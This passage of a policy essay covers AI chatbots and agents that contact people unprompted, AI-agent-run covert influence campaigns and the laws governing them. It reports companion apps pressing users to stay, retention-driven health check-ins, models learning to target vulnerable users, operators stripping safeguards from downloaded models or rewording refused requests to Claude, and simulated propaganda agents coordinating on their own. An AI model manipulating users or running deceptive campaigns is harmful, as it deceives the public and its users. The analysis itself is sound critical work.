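These cases differ in what would have stopped the chatbot from sending the message, which can't be seen in the message itself. The chatbot would not have sent the reminder if Dana hadn't asked for it, or the check-in if she had mentioned a haircut instead of a scan. It would not have sent the third message if she had already paid for another year.

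Another test is whether the app could add its reason without spoiling the effect. Adding "You asked me to check" or "you said you were worried" would not weaken the message. Adding "Our software predicts that you will cancel tomorrow" would ruin it, because it works only while Dana takes it for concern. On Susser and colleagues' account, that makes the message manipulation, provided somebody intended the concealment. It is worse because the software used her fear about her health to keep her from cancelling. A message about film soundtracks sent for the same reason would be much less exploitative. Omni's sample belongs in that category, since its purpose was retention but its subject was harmless.

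A company can profit from a check-in that also helps the user, just as dentists earn money when patients respond to a reminder that benefits them. But a company should not use profit to decide whom to message or when. A developer can easily break this rule by accident. It might begin with honest check-ins, measure which ones reduce cancellations, and let the software drop the others. After a few rounds, the software is selecting messages for keeping subscribers rather than for helping them, although nobody decided that it should.

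### How long consent lasts

People who sign up for a chatbot consent to get answers from it. Whether they also consent to it messaging them first depends on what they understood when they signed up. Someone who asks a dot to watch the price of a television has clearly agreed to a text when the price drops. Someone who switches on texting for "updates that may be relevant" has agreed to something much vaguer, because the software determines what is relevant.

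Permission for a particular task should last as long as the task. Once Dana has bought the television, she has no reason to hear about televisions. General permission to start conversations should expire unless the user renews it. Omni's rules sensibly treated old conversations as stale and an unanswered message as a refusal. Treating silence as a refusal would be a bad rule for alerts, though, because a person who reads that a flight is late may have no reason to reply but would certainly want to know about the next delay.

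Relationships with companions also change after people sign up. An earlier study by De Freitas, cited by Harvard Gazette, found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. Someone who joined out of curiosity and has since fallen in love will find "I miss you" much harder to ignore than on the first day. Their original consent did not cover this change, which is a reason to ask for consent again.

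Consent also has to be easy to withdraw, and a pause button is less useful if the app makes people feel cruel for pressing it. Users who say goodbye are withdrawing consent for the evening, but more than a third of the five apps' replies to goodbyes pressed the user to stay.

An agent may involve people who never consented. The Meta employee had at least chosen to use Muse, but her sister had only sent a message on Signal.

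### Reminders and company for lonely people

The case for letting software message users first is strongest for practical matters. People forget appointments, miss price drops and don't notice when a bill goes up, and they don't always know what to ask for. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, made this argument for Pulse in 2025, comparing it to the personal help that only the wealthiest could afford (Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025)). The argument is convincing, although the evidence so far consists mostly of companies' own examples. A $300 refund is clearly valuable, but it would help to know how often a dot obtains one and how many useless texts come with it.

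It is harder to judge whether chatbots should message lonely people first to offer company. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that AI companions reduce loneliness, mainly by making people feel heard. In one part of that work, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. This supports making companions available, but the researchers arranged those conversations, so the results do not show that an unexpected message would help in the same way. It might help more, since people who feel low often find it hard to start a conversation.

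Lonely people are the most likely to answer a chatbot that messages first. If a company rewards its software for replies, the software will learn to message them most, whether or not it does them good, much as Williams and Carroll's models learned to single out vulnerable simulated users. A company that wants to help lonely people should measure whether they feel less lonely after a month, and count it as a success if some of them stop needing the app. Time spent in the app can't show whether they feel less lonely, because it rises both when the chatbot helps them and when the chatbot makes leaving difficult.

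Warnings may offer some protection. According to the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the farewell research, people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. But this only helps users who notice the manipulation, and someone in love with a companion has reason not to notice it.

### Minors

Muse and dots are for people aged 18 and over. Companion apps are a greater concern, because adolescents make up a large share of their users and may be more open to emotional influence, as De Freitas and colleagues note. Their experiments included only adults and so don't show how long a 14-year-old would stay.

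The arguments from consent are much weaker for children. A teenager can understand what agreeing to homework reminders involves, but agreeing to messages from a companion that will remember every confidence requires foreseeing an attachment that many adults do not foresee. A parent can agree to the account but will not see each message. OpenAI offers parental controls for teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and Robbie Torney of the advocacy group Common Sense Media calls them "a good starting point" that works best alongside continuing conversations at home.

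For minors, the sensible default is to allow reminders they have asked for and to prohibit companion chatbots from starting emotional conversations or pressing them to stay when they say goodbye. Some lonely teenagers would miss a message that might have comforted them, but they could still open the app themselves, and the app could then direct them to a person. The rule depends on the company knowing which users are under 18, and asking users to type in their age does not establish that. A later section covers what the law requires of companion chatbots.

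## Influence campaigns run by AI agents

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had begun handing covert influence campaigns to AI agents. These are organised attempts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them. The little that is known about the results suggests they were poor. A company may change a chatbot that presses people to stay if they complain, but complaints don't work against a covert campaign because its operator wants people to be deceived. These campaigns therefore raise the question of who has duties when the operator accepts none. They also show a limit of human approval, which would have prevented much of the harm in the earlier cases.

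### The campaigns reported in September 2026

The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of the investigation, reports that AI agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. The groups behind the campaigns used Chinese models that anyone can download and modified them to bypass their safeguards. US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

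US officials, whom the summary does not name, said that agents had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages, and that this was one of the first times anyone had used Chinese models that way. The officials may have good reasons to protect their sources, but readers cannot check how much the agents did alone. An outsider could easily miss a person who picked the topics each week.

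The Times reported that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders used to work for the spyware maker NSO Group, ran about 1,000 accounts using agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's elections. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, denied that the company runs influence campaigns and called the work defensive research into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models. He said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful at boosting engagement. If IntelEye did buy the accounts, the agents did not open them, so the claim that agents handled every stage does not hold for this operation.

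Posting on both sides could have been research, an attempt to stir up an argument, or a rehearsal for a client. Even if it was research, that would not settle the ethical question, because the people who read these comments, like the members of the Reddit forum, had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

### What the developers have documented

The Jerusalem Post also quotes an August report in which Meta described AI as "embedded within automated systems that can produce, adapt, and distribute content". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest public account, covering nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. People ran several of these operations themselves and used Claude as an extra writer or editor, so those operations were not agent-run in the sense the officials described.

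In an operation in Bangladesh, one person produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. The intended viewers were rural supporters with limited literacy. Once the operator had set up the software, it wrote the material and queued videos with little supervision. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

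Other operators were businesses. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and the operation sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real people.

Anthropic rates reach on a six-category scale, where category one means that content stayed within a single community on one platform. It put four of the nine operations in the two lowest categories. The highest rating, a four, went to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast daily on an established FM radio station. The model helped write the scripts, but the operation's reach came from the station's existing audience.

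OpenAI's reports describe similar attempts to appear credible. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that used false-front journalists and a think tank. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August the company banned accounts from Russia that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Users of the accounts in the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also asked ChatGPT to help automate their work across several social media platforms.

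These reports cannot show how common such campaigns are. Anthropic selected its most notable cases and cannot see what happens to content after it leaves Claude. Neither company can see campaigns that run on downloaded models, the kind the Times described.

### Ten agents and a fictitious candidate

Two research teams have simulated whole influence campaigns, with software playing both the propagandists and the public. The simulations test what agents can organise by themselves, but not whether they can persuade real people.

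*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 50 AI agents on an imitation of X. Ten were operators that had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts, half of them sympathetic to the campaign's politics and half opposed. The candidate was fictitious, according to *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), an article from the University of Southern California, where much of the research team works.

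The researchers compared three conditions and ran each three times. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who the other operators were. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and suggested tactics, which a separate agent combined into a joint plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
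| Similarity of operators' posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (1 = identical) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

On several measures, agents that only knew who their teammates were coordinated about as closely as agents that planned together. Orlando and colleagues find this striking because, they say, the agents had no explicit guidelines for coordinating. But their appendix says the prompt for the agents that only knew their teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, these agents coordinated at least partly because the prompt told them to.

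AI operators that did not know one another still sent 82% of their re-shares to fellow operators, whereas choosing at random among the other 49 accounts would have given about 18%. Agents with the same goal, hashtag and underlying model apparently need little planning to amplify one another.

Better coordination brought more re-shares from ordinary users, but not more comments or a more diverse audience. The researchers note that using a hashtag does not necessarily mean endorsing the campaign. Ballon reports that they later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and found consistent results.

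### IO Factory

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation that linked planning, posting, exposure and measurement. In the main experiments, a manager agent and 1,000 operator agents tried to influence 10,000 simulated users. The system recorded which users saw which posts, and the manager could revise its guidance based on the measured effects, which makes this a persuasion loop. People chose the belief to change, the direction of the change and the limits beforehand. The agents then chose every individual action, as Olejnik explains in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*.

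Each simulated user had a score from 0 to 10 for a belief such as trust in public institutions. When a user encountered a relevant post, the score changed by:

Δ = p · τ · u · r · λ · d · γ

A language model rated the post's persuasiveness (p), the direction it pushed in (d), and the model's own confidence in that reading (γ). τ is the user's trust in the source, u is a weight for that user, and r is a weight for repeated exposure to the same post. The researchers set λ, the rate at which the user's belief can change.

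The researchers ran each experiment 13 times and paired each run with one that had the same users but no campaign. To measure the campaign's effect, they subtracted the change without the campaign from the change with it. The campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

Those numbers depend heavily on the formula. Doubling λ would roughly double the change in belief, even if the posts stayed the same. The simulation assumes that persuasive posts from trusted sources move people, so it cannot test whether they do, and Olejnik and colleagues say that it does not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation also had one operator for every ten users. Matching that ratio on a platform with 100 million users would take 10 million fake accounts, and IntelEye had trouble keeping 1,000 working.

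The simulation shows that a downloadable model can run every stage of a campaign without a person choosing the posts. This makes the officials' account more plausible but does not confirm it, since real platforms try to remove fake accounts and real users can ignore them.

### Producing content and changing opinion

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, Renée DiResta (2026), who studies online propaganda, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The distinction matters because output is much easier to count than influence. For example, few people responded to LKM's 8,913 articles, which makes that number less alarming.

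OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped propagandists with volume and translation but did not solve their main problem, which was reaching people in a way that seems credible. Agents may weaken this argument a little, since fake accounts can now hold a conversation, as DiResta notes in Georgetown McCourt School's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*. Chatbots can change opinions when people agree to talk to them, but a fake account first has to get someone to reply.

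In the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University argue that propaganda can succeed without changing anyone's opinion. They tracked 11 false stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his family, which a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 had invented and spread through influencers. The researchers could count the posts about one story, on Cartier jewellery, because almost nobody had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before. In the week after a story appeared, it made up on average about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy on X. Linvill argues that this can mislead policymakers about what the public believes.

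The 8% figure is better evidence than either simulation because it comes from a real platform, but it only measures attention. People who mock or debunk the jewellery story also use the word "Cartier", and we cannot tell from the figure whether any policymaker drew the wrong conclusion. The campaign also relied on influencers who already had an audience, which supports Nimmo's point about distribution.

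Still, Linvill is right that a false impression of public opinion can do harm even if it changes no votes. Suppose most residents of a town want a bus lane, 400 fake accounts object to it, and the council gives up the plan. The residents have lost the bus lane even though none of them changed their mind. Residents who wrongly think they are outnumbered may also stop speaking up. Even if every objection made a fair point about parking, the campaign would still be deceptive about how many people hold that view.

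Some operators try to influence officials directly. Anthropic linked one such operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation produced testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and deliberately left the UAE out of both speeches. A campaign like that could succeed by misleading a few diplomats, regardless of public opinion.

### What approval and staff can prevent

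Requiring a person to approve each action helps only if that person might object. Someone who had read Heifer's refusal would have stopped AI Village's false endorsements, but an operator who wants false endorsements will approve them.

In one of Anthropic's nine cases, the operation had its own approval committee. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had an agent imitate a real activist and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. The committee could keep the content in line with the group's views, but it had no reason to protect the people being deceived, and a legal requirement for approval would not have given it one. An operator using a downloaded model could also ignore the requirement without the developer noticing.

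The smaller need for staff matters more, because a large campaign used to require writers, translators and people to run the accounts, and any of them could refuse an order, do the work badly or talk to a journalist. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic evidently saw employees as a risk, and used Claude both to draft contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to recommend which employees to dismiss. The operator in Bangladesh worked alone and so did not face this risk.

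The possibility that staff will leak was never a strong safeguard against influence campaigns, since propaganda offices have always found willing workers, but it gets stronger as the staff grows. If each employee independently has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, an office of 50 has a 64% chance of at least one leak that year, compared with 4% for an office of two.

A model can also refuse, but in two cases the operator worked around the refusal. Claude declined to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, which would have exposed them to action by the security forces, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In Malaysia, an operator reworded the requests Claude had refused and continued building an election-manipulation platform. An employee who refuses may remember the request and report it years later. The developer of a hosted model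 can monitor the account and ban it, as Anthropic did in both cases, but if the operator downloads the model, there may be no outside witness.

### Duties when the operator accepts none

The operator is still most to blame. Other parties have duties because they can foresee the deception and prevent some of it with reasonable effort.

Developers that host their own models can ban operators and warn one another. A ban by one company achieves little if the operator can move to another. Anthropic found the operation in Kenya, which produced fake grassroots posts, through a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after being removed.

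A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot ban users or recall the model, so its duties come mostly before release. It should test how easily users can remove the safeguards and how well the model can then run a campaign, and publish enough of the results for platforms to prepare. It is harder to decide whether the developer should withhold the weights. Openly available models have benefits, including for research on defences, and both simulations used them. Operators could also switch to a model that is already available. These campaigns have performed poorly so far, so the risk they pose does not seem enough on its own to justify withholding a model. That could change if agents become much better at finding an audience.

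Platforms have the most practical power over these campaigns, because a campaign on social media needs accounts there. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) points out that older bot farms could be detected because they repeated themselves. Since agents can write every post differently, the University of Southern California researchers suggest looking at how accounts behave as a group, such as whether they quickly promote one another's posts. But volunteers for a real candidate do that too. The simulation compared its operators with ordinary users, so it does not show how often such a test would flag honest campaigners. Platforms should therefore let people appeal and give outside researchers enough data to check the results.

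Platforms may not want to look very hard for bots. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that aggressive bot detection could shrink a platform's active user base. This is a good reason not to let platforms alone decide how aggressively to detect bots.

States, unlike platforms, can investigate across companies and punish operators, but some states are operators themselves. Anthropic's cases involved officials or institutions from Russia, Iran and the UAE, and Biddle (2025) reports in *Pentagon Document* that the United States was interested in acquiring technology for AI-generated propaganda overseas. *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, discusses a role for AI agents in American information operations. A government may feel it has to answer its rivals' propaganda, but it can do so under its own name, with labelled advertisements if necessary. Foreigners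 are as entitled as its own citizens to know who is addressing them.

States should also keep watching for such campaigns. Jackson says that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor them. The public could learn little before the November elections. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the three countries were active online, but it was unclear whether they were using AI-planned campaigns against the vote. When officials do find a campaign, they should publish as much of the evidence as they safely can. With a list of the accounts and their posting times, outside researchers could at least test the claim that agents were running them.

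## Laws on manipulation, disclosure and automated contact

Most operators in the earlier cases were companies, charities or researchers that courts and regulators can act against, though the people behind a covert influence campaign may ignore the law. Existing law is strongest on false advertising and automated phone calls, and weakest on messages that sell nothing. It rarely requires a person to approve a message, but the EU's AI Act exempts certain published text from labelling if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes responsibility for it.

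### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, the ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
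3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act does not define manipulation. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describes manipulative techniques as those designed or objectively aimed to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. The ban covers both hidden influence and influence that people notice but cannot resist, so the Commission's definition of manipulation is broader than Susser and colleagues'.

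The Commission says that a system can meet the "purposefully" condition without any human intending it to, for example if it learned in training that manipulation earns better ratings. An operator who never reads the messages is therefore not automatically exempt. This reading would cover the models that Williams and Carroll trained on approval from simulated users. Incidental manipulation does not count if the provider took suitable precautions. Invented facts might not count as a deceptive technique if the company warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system away from sensitive subjects such as health and elections.

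This reading is sensible, since otherwise a company could avoid the ban by not checking what its system does. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge may find this reading hard to reconcile with the word "purposefully". The Commission itself says the bans should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

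"Objective or effect" means that either an intention to distort behaviour or a likelihood of distorting it is enough. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but when messages are personalised, they can instead consider how the technique would affect a particular individual.

Most of the earlier cases would not meet the harm condition. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and weighs how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. An unnecessary sales call with a payroll company falls far below the threshold. However many people are affected, the Commission says the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. This leaves a serious gap, because a chatbot that covertly shifts public opinion would do hardly any single user much harm and so might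 escape the ban.

Companion apps come closer to being prohibited. In its examples, the Commission treats an app as harmful if it makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, but not if it is merely engaging. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness is not listed, but the Commission says that exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

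### Telling people that an AI system is writing

Article 50 requires disclosure whether or not anyone suffers harm, and has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), amendments the EU made to the Act in the weeks before that date postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change the substance of the disclosure duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments also left Article 5's ban on manipulation unchanged, while adding two bans to that article, covering AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material.

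The Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk if voters see their output directly. High-risk systems need human oversight, but because of the postponement, this requirement starts more than a year later than planned. Even then, a person will only have to be able to supervise the system, not approve each message.

Article 50(1) requires the provider, the company that supplies an AI system under its own name, to design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI. HubSpot, for example, is the provider of its prospecting agent, while the payroll company that uses it is a "deployer", the Act's term for an operator. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this requirement to agents that manage correspondence or negotiate, even if the agent writes first. An AI label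 at the top of an email would be enough, but a notice in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" would not.

The Commission adds that agents must disclose whom they are acting for. This helps recipients who want to complain, but a court might not enforce it, because the Act itself only requires that people be told they are dealing with AI.

The Commission does not require an AI label where a person has properly reviewed the text and sent it as the recipient's real correspondent. Being able to intervene is not enough. In the EU, an email sent under HubSpot's "Send without review" setting therefore needs a label, while one sent under "Review emails" may not, as long as Sam actually reads it.

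### Published text that a person has reviewed

Article 50(4) requires the deployer to label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The deployer is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission interprets the rule's subject matter broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety and science. "Published" means available to a fairly large and indefinite number of people, so private letters and emails don't count. Most advertising copy also falls outside the rule, unless it makes claims about matters such as health, safety or sustainability.

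Under the Commission's standard for review, someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check, a cursory approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. Whoever is responsible should also publish their identity and contact details.

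Free Systems' agencies would not have met this standard, because models did all the checking. If those agencies ran advertisements in the EU for a study of AI and dictatorship, any text beyond a slogan would probably need a label.

The Zurich team's Reddit comments would not qualify for the exception either, because the reviewers let invented biographies through and nobody accepted responsibility by name. The labelling duty might still not have applied, because the Act excludes AI systems that exist solely for scientific research, and the Commission extends the exclusion to the text they produce. The Commission notes that research ethics and data protection rules still apply.

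The exemption makes sense if a label is meant to warn readers that nobody has vouched for the text. An editor who checks an AI-written article and publishes it under the newspaper's name has given readers most of the assurance they need. The exemption makes less sense if readers have a right to know what wrote the article. In practice, readers also cannot see the review, so a missing label could mean that the editor was careful or careless, or that the publisher ignored the law.

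A deployer must label a "deep fake" even if an editor approved it. A deep fake is an image, recording or video that resembles real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission's examples include a realistic video of simulated customers using a product. Providers must also mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to do so. Violations of Article 50 can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

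### Permission to make contact

The United States lets companies email strangers until they opt out. Under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, a commercial email must be identifiable as an advertisement and include truthful sender information, an honest subject line, a postal address and a way to opt out. The sender must honour an opt-out within ten business days. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per email, but ordinary recipients cannot sue. The email to Dana in the payroll example has no address or opt-out, so it would break this law even if every word were true.

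In the EU, by contrast, Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company sends marketing emails to individuals, although it may email existing customers about similar products if they can easily refuse. Member states can set looser rules for emails to businesses, so whether the payroll agent could email Dana's bakery without consent would depend on the country.

The difference between opt-out and consent rules matters more when agents send the messages. Opting out stops only one sender, and only after it has written, so a recipient may have to refuse every company that runs an agent. Requiring consent puts the work on the companies instead, but it also blocks the occasional welcome offer from a little-known small firm.

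American law is much stricter about phone calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the FCC, the US communications regulator, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are artificial. JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* quotes the FCC's reason, that "a person is not speaking them". Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* recounts that, shortly before the ruling, New Hampshire voters received calls that faked President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary.

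Unless an exemption applies, callers who use AI voices must now get prior consent, identify who is responsible for the call, and respect opt-outs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) notes that the rules cover informational calls as well as marketing calls. Marketing calls require written consent, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *TCPA unsolicited robocall ban now includes AI generated voices* (2024). Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

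Later developments have been less decisive. In September 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new rules for them, including a requirement to tell people during the call that they are hearing AI. CallSphere's *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI phone agents, called the matter unsettled in 2026. The FCC has also delayed a rule that would treat a person's refusal of one kind of automated call or text from a company as a refusal of all of them. Kelley Drye's *Important “Robocall” Regulatory Updates* (2026) reports that the FCC extended the delay in January.

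The 2024 ruling may also be open to challenge. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of this Act. A court could therefore decide for itself whether an AI voice is artificial, though it would probably agree with the FCC that it is.

### False claims that nobody intended

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. A seller whose model made up a claim about a silicone watch case, as one did in El and Zou's experiment, could not defend the claim by saying no employee had read it.

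The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive works similarly. The European Commission notes that authorities need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts that decision. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans manipulative AI, the directive does not require significant harm, so it is much more useful for ordinary sales messages.

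*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot's false answer to a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after the trip.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one page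 over another. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees.

This was a small claim, and the decision binds no other court. Its reasoning is still hard to fault, because the airline chose to answer customers through a chatbot and was better placed than Moffatt to check the chatbot's answers. Similarly, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority says in its guidance on AI agents that a business is responsible for its agent's dealings with consumers just as it would be for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent.

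But Moffatt was a customer who relied on the answer and lost money. The charities that received false claims about Heifer's endorsement mostly ignored them, so they would have had no losses to recover.

### State laws on bots and companions

Several US states require disclosure in particular situations. Since 2019, California has banned passing off a bot as human in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law applies only if the operator intends to mislead, so someone who merely left a salesperson's name in the sender field could deny breaking it. It covers automated accounts on public websites and apps, and probably does not cover email. Utah requires businesses to disclose that their chatbot is AI when a consumer clearly asks.

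Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to give regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human, and operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. It also requires chatbots to suggest a break at least every three hours to users the company knows are minors, and it lets users harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

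Neither law prevents a companion from messaging first or from pressing an adult who says goodbye to stay. Reminders that the companion is software would do little about the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues studied, since those users already knew it was software. Washington State's 2026 law goes further for minors by requiring companies, from January 2027, to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques, such as prompting a child to come back for emotional support. This requirement is close to the default suggested earlier for children, but it leaves lonely adults with little protection.

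In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so some of these rules may not last.

### A thank-you email, an advertisement and a sales call

These laws would have allowed Claude Opus 4.5's Christmas email to Rob Pike, which he objected to. CAN-SPAM and Article 13 do not cover the email because it advertised nothing, and the FTC Act mostly exempts charities such as Sage. If Pike had lived in the EU, Article 50(1) would probably have required the email to disclose that an AI system wrote it, but the email already did so.

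Data protection law comes closest to addressing the real complaint, that the agent had found a hidden address. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data whether or not the sender is selling anything, but it applies to organisations outside the EU mainly when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. A US charity that sends thank-you messages does neither, but a European charity would need a legal basis for using the address.

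The law deals much better with advertisements that the advertiser has not read. The advertiser can still be liable in both the US and the EU if the advertisement is likely to mislead buyers. Enforcement is weaker. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act itself, though many state laws let them sue. A first violation often leads to an order to stop rather than a fine.

The law is less clear about who is responsible for Meta's unapproved alterations. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, but that protection is doubtful when the platform created the misleading part. Under the AI Act, the European Commission treats whoever decides to use an AI system, and for what purpose, as the deployer. A company that hires an advertising agency without controlling whether the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same logic, Snag was not the deployer of the AI system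 that made pictures Snag had tried to prevent, and Meta probably was. Meta would then be responsible for labelling any of the pictures that counted as deep fakes. This interpretation fits the division of responsibility proposed earlier, but no court has confirmed it.

AI sales calls are the most tightly regulated of the three. In the US, a company needs written consent before making one, and a company that makes 10,000 without consent risks at least $5 million in damages. In the EU, Article 13 also requires consent for automated calls, and the agent must disclose that it is AI.

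The American rule, however, depends on the pitch being spoken. If the same agent puts the same pitch in an email, the company needs no consent. Text messages are in between, because the TCPA's consent rule for them depends mainly on the dialling equipment, which the Supreme Court defined narrowly in 2021. Treating these channels differently made sense when automated calls were the main nuisance, but it is hard to justify now that an agent can write to each person individually.

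### Private individuals and untraceable operators

The AI Act exempts individuals from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. If Rathbun's operator was a hobbyist, they would not have had to label the article about Scott Shambaugh. The exemption is reasonable for a student's essay or a family joke, but less so for an agent that publishes publicly around the clock, because the harm to the person it attacks does not depend on whether the operator earns money. Defamation law still applies, but Shambaugh would first have to identify someone he could sue.

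Disclosure rules have the same weakness. An operator who wants to deceive people will leave the label off, and a regulator cannot fine someone it cannot identify. In the New Hampshire case, the FCC was able to fine Steve Kramer, a political consultant, $6 million because investigators had traced the calls to him. Phone companies keep records that help investigators trace calls, but someone who runs a downloaded model through purchased social media accounts leaves much less evidence.

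Platforms are easier to find, but a platform that only carries other people's AI-generated content is not a deployer, and the European Commission merely encourages it to preserve labels and help users detect such content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, including those from deliberate manipulation of their services. These duties are a better tool than Article 50 against the covert campaigns described in the previous section because they do not depend on the operator's cooperation.

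### Free speech and the cost of compliance

Rules on automated messages also restrict speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court upheld a right to distribute anonymous political leaflets. A law that made every AI-written political message carry a label and a name would interfere with that right. It would also burden people who use a language model to express their own opinions because they write poorly or are working in a second language.

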